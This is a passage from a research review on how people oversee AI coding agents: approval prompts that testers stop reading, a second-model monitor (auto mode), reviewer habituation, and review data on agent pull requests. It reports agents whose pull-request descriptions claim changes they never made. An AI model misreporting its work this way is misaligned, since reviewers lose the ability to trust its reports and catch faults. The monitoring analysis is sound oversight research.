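People may also stop reading the prompts. Suppose testers at first read a fifth of them and approve the rest unread. Of the commands they read, they refuse 85% of the dangerous ones and 15% of the harmless ones, so their overall refusal rates are the 17% and 3% in the table. If they later read only about 6% of prompts, hits fall to 5% and false alarms to 0.9%. The sensitivity calculated from the formula would then fall to 0.73, although their judgement of the prompts they read had not changed. Complacency theory would predict this, since it attributes missed errors to attention that has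 moved elsewhere. Recording how long each prompt stayed on screen would help to identify the unread ones.

Becoming readier to say yes can be sensible. To keep expected losses as low as possible, a person should refuse a command only if its appearance is more typical of dangerous commands than of harmless ones by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *L*)

where *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *F* the cost of a needless refusal and *L* the loss from a missed danger. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a needless refusal costs two minutes. For a person with a sensitivity of 0.93, the criterion of 1.88 is best if a dangerous command would cost about 90 hours, and the more permissive 2.58 is best if it would cost about 47. A tester who stands to lose nothing should approve everything.

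### Planted bugs and AI labels

Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its commands. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully read most or all of an agent's code said they often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about the risks is evidently not enough to make people careful, though people who approve carelessly may also run into more incidents.

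The complexity of a code change seems to affect reviewers more than a label naming an AI as its author. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review code changes and decide whether to accept a suggested revision. They varied how complex the code was, whether the label named a human or an AI as the author, and whether the revision was correct. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and it did not detectably alter the effect of complexity.

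The label could still have a modest effect. If the two label groups were the same size and about half of each accepted the revision, a difference of ten percentage points would only just reach statistical significance.

Complexity could change reviewers' sensitivity or their criterion. If reviewers of complex code accept more wrong revisions and fewer correct ones, their sensitivity has fallen, meaning they have become worse at telling the two apart. If they accept more of both, their criterion may just have shifted, so that they more readily accept revisions they are unsure about. Either way, a programmer who gives an agent larger jobs over the months may miss more bugs without trusting it any more than before.

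An earlier laboratory study found that people fixed more bugs when they knew that an AI had written the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people from a university, most of them students, three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The code had 12 bugs, one of which made a zoo program give lions feathers. The researchers told half the participants where the code came from. Those participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person.

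The informed participants also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a higher mental workload. Of the 14 people who were not told about Copilot, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code. The result is fragile because each group had only 14 people and the p-value was 0.042.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Singh and colleagues compared an AI label with a human label, whereas Tang and colleagues compared an AI label with no label. The tasks also differed, since people can accept a suggestion with one click but must understand a program to repair it. Copilot also made errors that participants thought no human would make, so those who knew the source may have known what to look for. A programmer who has worked with an agent for six months already knows who wrote the code, so a label would add nothing.

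*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older experiment with 37 students, which found that they accepted pull requests slightly less often if the label named a machine as the author. The machine was an automated repair tool that predated language models.

Rahman and colleagues also describe a 2023 paper by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 people worked on programming tasks involving security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Assistants have improved so much since then that the finding is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI-written code. The study also looked at people writing code with help, not reviewing a finished change. But it shows that using an assistant can make people more confident in their work while making the work worse.

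### Feeling faster

A similar gap appeared when developers judged how much time AI saved them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they regularly worked on. After the developers defined each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for it.

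Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to make them faster, and after doing the tasks they still believed it had, estimating that it had cut their time by 20%.

Part of the reason may be that developers who finish a task with AI do not find out how long it would have taken without it. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback likewise deferred to a consistently wrong model about as much as to a consistently right one. Perceived speed is also only part of perceived competence. Someone may overestimate the time saved because the work felt easier, but still judge the quality of the code correctly.

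The slowdown finding is out of date. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity. In a controlled study, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, gave 20 students who regularly used Copilot an agent for the first time. With the agent, the students completed more tasks and spent about half as much of their own time, but they had trouble understanding what it did. Users can therefore be right that they saved time and still understand the result poorly.

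*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat its trial with newer tools from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

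Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. The follow-up produced no new comparison of perceived and measured speed, so it is unclear whether developers still overestimate the benefit by as much.

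Users still report large benefits from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains in value. They may have become more skilled, they may use AI more because they gain more from it, or their overestimates may have grown.

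METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff adjusted their estimates because they knew about the gap in the first trial, though their work may also differ from that of the other groups. If so, people can correct an inflated opinion of a tool after seeing measurements, even if months of use would not have changed it.

A fixed task avoids some of the follow-up's problems because participants cannot hold back the jobs they want AI for. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older model achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the two models, so it does not measure the benefit of using AI over working without it. But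 the same design could test perceived competence if researchers also asked participants how much their model had helped.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) studied developers who used AI to help them review code, and 46% of those surveyed worried that overreliance would make reviews shallower. The developers offered helpful strategies for the other severe challenges, such as imprecise comments, but none for overreliance.

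Having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, a common suggestion, did not prevent deference in the population quiz or in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied. People answered first, and many still switched to wrong advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may still help somewhat. With code, a programmer who works out a full solution before reading the agent's has done much of the job by hand. Deciding in advance which tests the change must pass would take less work.

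Another option is to send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 such questions. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had answered correctly. On the others, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted the AI's wrong answer more than half the time.

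Having the AI help with subtasks instead of showing its answers barely changed accuracy on questions the AI got wrong (+1.2 points), and the reported differences imply that it lowered accuracy by about eight points on questions the AI got right. Over all 122 questions, showing the answers raised accuracy by about ten points, while help with subtasks lowered it by about two. Hiding the AI's answer to prevent copying may therefore prevent more correct answers than wrong ones. However, these were test questions, and a person reviewing an agent's action cannot avoid seeing what the agent proposes.

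An agent's makers could also occasionally plant a fake dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment, and tell users immediately if they approved it. This would give users the feedback that made people in Jones and colleagues' experiments defer much less to a misleading model. If one prompt in every hundred were fake, someone who answers fifty prompts a day would see about 125 fakes in a working year, enough to estimate their catch rate to within about six percentage points.

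The time lost to fake dangerous commands depends on how they change a user's behavior. Suppose they only make the user less willing to approve commands, so that refusals rise from 5% back to 17% of dangerous commands and from 0.5% back to 3% of harmless ones. In a year of 12,500 prompts, the user would refuse about 310 more harmless commands and, at two minutes each, lose more than ten hours. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the user would stop an extra 0.15 dangerous commands a year. The fakes would save time overall only if each dangerous command stopped saved more than about 70 hours, not counting any extra time spent reading. Users might also start to assume that every alarming command is fake.

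Replacing the human approver with a second model, auto mode, worked far better in Anthropic's test. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through. These figures imply that testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands auto mode missed and 15% of the rest, so commands that got past auto mode tended to get past people too. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

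A fair comparison also needs auto mode's false-alarm rate on the testers' harmless commands. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but the figure would also include mistaken blocks. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People might catch more mistakes when reviewing an agent's plan than when reviewing a single command, but the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code does not show that they do. Researchers could test this by planting the same mistake, such as deleting old records before backing them up, in a plan for some people and in a single command for others. They would also need to count needless rejections and measure reading time in both groups. Reviewing a plan cannot catch an agent that later departs from it.

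Many developers would prefer protection that does not depend on their attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, more than half of the answers about what would justify giving agents more autonomy cited bounded powers, observable actions or reversible effects. A sandbox or a backup still works when a person's attention lapses after many prompts, but it cannot take back a sent email or a leaked password, so attention is better reserved for actions like those.

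## How reviewers treat code written by agents

In the largest experiment on authorship labels, naming an AI as the author had no clear effect on whether developers accepted wrong code. But when asked, most practitioners say they hold AI-written changes to a stricter standard than human-written ones. Review records from GitHub only partly support this.

### The standards reviewers report

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, almost half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each practitioner answered matched questions about pull requests written by human developers and pull requests written mainly by an AI, so each person's standards for the two can be compared.

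Among respondents, 64.9% initially trusted the code less when a change was AI-written, 24.3% trusted it the same and 10.9% trusted it more. Some 61.1% required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. The researchers also asked what respondents would do if one part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time.

| Respondents who | Human-written change | AI-written change |
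|---|---|---|
| start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| would block approval until they resolve the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| would approve and make a note of the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| would stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

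*Answers to matched questions in Rahman and colleagues*

When code is written by AI, reviewers seem to rely on their own reasoning rather than on trust in the author. For human-written changes, 77.9% of respondents considered the author's track record. For AI-written changes, 32.3% considered the AI tool's reputation, and 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted it. About half (52.6%) sometimes accepted difficult logic because they trusted a human author's reasoning, but only 15.0% trusted an AI's output because the tests passed.

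Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65.0% against 52.1%) but less likely to treat tests as sufficient. Their caution makes sense because the same misunderstanding can produce both the code and its tests. If an agent wrongly assumes that prices include tax, it may write a faulty invoice calculation and a test that expects the faulty total.

Relying on one's own reasoning improves oversight only if the reasoning is good. Developers in the labelling experiment accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. A reviewer can think through every critical case that comes to mind, feel sure of the result, and still miss an important one.

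Agent-written code also raises a problem of ownership. A reviewer can ask a human author why a function retries three times, but the person who prompted an agent may not know. For human-written changes, 16.3% of respondents wanted the submitter to state that they could explain and maintain the code, compared with 33.9% for AI-written changes. The share who wanted a named maintainer was about the same for both (13.8% and 12.6%).

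All these answers describe what people believe they do. Respondents considered human and AI changes side by side, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents from developers who had posted review comments on GitHub, so people who approve changes without commenting are probably under-represented.

### One developer and their own agent

Much of the evidence about actual reviews comes from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. Its curated subset contains 33,596 pull requests created between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) sorted 25,264 of these that had been merged or closed by who was involved. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, a single developer both reviewed and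 edited the agent's code in 78.9% of the sorted pull requests.

Other counts from AIDev make it doubtful that the 78.9% reflects close supervision. That share comes to about 19,900 pull requests, but *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 24.2% of the curated set, about 8,100, received a formal review. Most of the developers in Raida's figure must therefore have done something less than a formal review. Raida's method also identifies the people who merged or closed each pull request, so many of the "reviewers" may only have clicked the merge button.

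Who did the editing is also uncertain. When a developer launches Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the agent's pull requests appear under the developer's name. Raida excluded edits whose author or description named an agent, but would have counted an agent's unlabelled edits under the developer's account as the developer's own.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests. Reviewers edited the code in only 7.7% of them. In 79.1%, there were neither reviewer edits nor a visible exchange of feedback. Only one of the 167 Codex pull requests had either. Raida's similar figure of 78.9% describes nearly the opposite situation.

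Code without a recorded review may still have been read. Developers who launch an agent can inspect its work in their own editor before the pull request exists, and they have little reason to leave comments for themselves. A missing review is more worrying when the code came from a stranger's agent, because the reviewers cannot have watched it being written.

### Projects where other people review

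Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's curated set. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. But in projects for which the researchers also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The published counts imply a rate of only about 10% for agents' pull requests in the other projects.

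Whether anyone reviews a code change may depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. But the comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so reviewers may participate equally in both cases and still differ in how carefully they review.

The comments did differ in content. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues could not tell whether people gave these instructions after reading the code closely or after seeing only a red warning.

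Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers' conversations were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, averaging about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, involved a person reviewing an agent's code.

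The extra comments include the agent's own replies, so they do not necessarily reflect greater care. In one exchange of 16 turns, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it could not. Reviewers also asked fewer questions about agents' code. Attempts to understand a change made up 17% of their opening comments, compared with 31% for human-written code. This matches the survey, in which 70.9% of respondents would ask for clarification of human-written changes, but only 50.0% would for AI-written ones.

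Longer conversations are compatible with missing reviews because Zhong and colleagues counted only conversations that had started. They also identified agents by their accounts, so they would usually have counted code as human-written if a developer's own agent submitted it under the developer's name. Their result mostly concerns agents with their own accounts, such as GitHub Copilot, while Codex dominates AIDev.

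The records also come from different periods. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. It may have fallen because projects became more careful, or because agents spread to projects that already required reviews. AIDev stops in July 2025, so its high rates of missing review may describe a brief early phase.

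Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings can reverse with a small change in definition. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The survey's stricter standards make most sense for code from someone else's agent, whereas much of the repository data comes from developers merging code from their own agents.

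### More code than anyone can read

Reviewers may also check each change less carefully because they have too much to read, even if they trust agents no more than before. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day for review and, as in the earlier example, reading a pull request for *t* minutes catches 1 − e^(−*t*/5) of its errors. With five pull requests a day, each gets 12 minutes and the reviewer misses about 9% of errors. With fifteen, each gets four minutes and the reviewer misses about 45%. Since there are also three times as many changes, about fifteen times as many errors get through.

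Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, and many of the writers described this pressure. According to the theory, a heavier load makes reviews shallower and lowers reviewers' motivation, which makes the reviews shallower still. The theory summarises practitioners' beliefs, and the researchers present it as something to test.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts about low-quality AI output on Reddit and Hacker News. One developer described a team of six reviewers receiving 30 pull requests a day. Others felt they were the first people to look at the code, and that colleagues were using them to find out what to ask the AI for next. The study searched for the phrase "AI slop", so it mainly found people with complaints.

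The median project in Raida's data received one or two agent pull requests in three months. Projects with up to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few very heavy users pulled up that average. Raida told Help Net Security that even small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests mostly kept to a single reviewer. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. Groups more often dealt with repairs and single reviewers with new features, so the similar rates don't show that a second reviewer adds nothing. The rates also don't measure how the merged code performed later.

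Some teams limit reviewers' workload with rules about what they will review. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues studied, developers mentioned refusing pull requests of more than 500 lines, requiring authors to review their own code first, and having them explain it in a live meeting. Such rules return some of the work to the person who ran the agent. They also make refusals easier to explain, since the reviewer does not have to prove that an AI wrote the code.

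*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners were willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, included evidence beyond automatic checks, and was backed by a responsive person who would maintain the code. The paper also cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, which found rules on AI contributions in 118. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI help, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

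These rules can change how much reviewers check an agent's code without changing anyone's opinion of the agent. A team that refuses large pull requests may read the remaining ones more closely. It may also turn away good work, particularly from newcomers who do not know the rules.

Teams can use AI reviewers to check some of their code, but developers often ignore the suggestions. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions were presumably wrong or trivial, but someone still had to read them to judge that.

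### Scientists checking their own analyses

Scientists often write code that nobody else will review. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of researchers at American universities. Each account described one recent task, how an AI tool helped, and how the researcher decided whether the result was acceptable.

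Just over half of respondents (52.8%) mentioned running the code, including those who wrote only that they had "tested" it. Others mentioned reading the code or looking at its output or plots. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. These figures may understate how much people checked, since respondents did not have to list every check.

Running the code will catch crashes, but a statistical analysis can run without crashing and still be wrong. If a script drops every patient with a missing blood test without warning, it may produce a graph that looks plausible but describes the wrong population. Scientists are especially vulnerable to such errors because they often do not know in advance what the right answer looks like.

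Researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers rated the tool above themselves, while more experienced ones did the reverse. If researchers are confident in a check because they already trust the tool, their confidence is a poor guide to whether the check would have caught a mistake.

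### The agent's account of its own work

An overloaded reviewer may read the agent's description of a change instead of the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests and found a clear mismatch in 406 (1.7%). In a sample of 432 pull requests with full or partial mismatches, the most common problem (45.4%) was that the description claimed changes the agent had not made.

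That rate is low, but the method could detect only rough mismatches. It compared the length of the description with the size of the change, and checked whether the file types matched the type of task. A description that falsely claimed the change fixed a bug could still pass. In a test sample, the method missed 45% of even the rough mismatches.

Projects merged only 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the changes, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Reviewers may have noticed the false descriptions, or they may have rejected the changes for other reasons. Some descriptions were placeholders for work the agent had barely begun, and few projects would have merged that work anyway.

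One respondent in the survey by Rahman and colleagues wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." An agent's description of a change is weak evidence that the change is good if the agent would have written much the same thing about a bad one. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, and it reports success for 95% of the good ones and 80% of the faulty ones. A report of success should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault from 5% to only about 4.2%. Passing a test that nearly all good changes pass and most faulty ones fail would lower it much further.

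A summary can still help a reviewer decide where to look. If an agent reports adding a check for expired passwords, the reviewer can treat that mainly as a claim to test, then find the check and try an expired password to get evidence about the code.

### The same reviewers over seven months

Two papers use the same AIDev data to follow individual reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* tracks 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Of these reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

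In the same projects, approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. The typical size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, so reviewers were not approving more of them just because they had become smaller.

The paper also treats a decline in comments as a sign of falling effort, but the decline may be largely another result of the rise in approvals. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Over the same span, the share of reviews that did not approve the change fell by 20%, from 72.1% to 57.6%. Reviewers usually have less to criticise in a change they approve. If approving reviews contained no comments, the others would have averaged about 1.4 comments at both the beginning and the end.

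The follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), examined how the comments were worded. The comments averaged 17.6 words at the beginning and 17.5 at the end, and showed no steady decline in technical detail or constructive suggestions. Individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but not in a common direction. These results give little support to the idea that reviewers write emptier comments as they get used to agents, but they don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes they approve.

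The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Reviewers may have had a longer queue or given agents' code lower priority. Either could lead to hasty approvals, but waiting time doesn't measure how long they spent reading the code.

Neither paper measured the quality of the code. If agents improved during those seven months, reviewers were right to approve more of their work. *Habituation at the Gate* attributes the rise to reviewers' experience rather than the date, but each reviewer gained experience over the same months, so its analysis cannot fully separate the two.

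Agarwal and colleagues contrast this evidence of weakening oversight with their own finding that fewer agent pull requests go unreviewed. Both can be true, because a project may start reviewing changes it used to merge unseen while its experienced reviewers approve a larger share of what they read. The reviewer data also end in July 2025, around when unreviewed pull requests began to decline.

Neither paper can show that growing trust caused the extra approvals, because neither includes reviewers' opinions of the agents. Rahman and colleagues did ask reviewers for their opinions, but only once. The typical respondent trusted AI-written changes one step less than human ones, whether they had reviewed many or few, and the gap was only slightly smaller among people with more exposure (a correlation of −0.13). If the same is true of the reviewers in AIDev, they came to approve more of the agents'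 code without trusting it much more. This could happen if the code improved or the queue of changes awaiting review grew.
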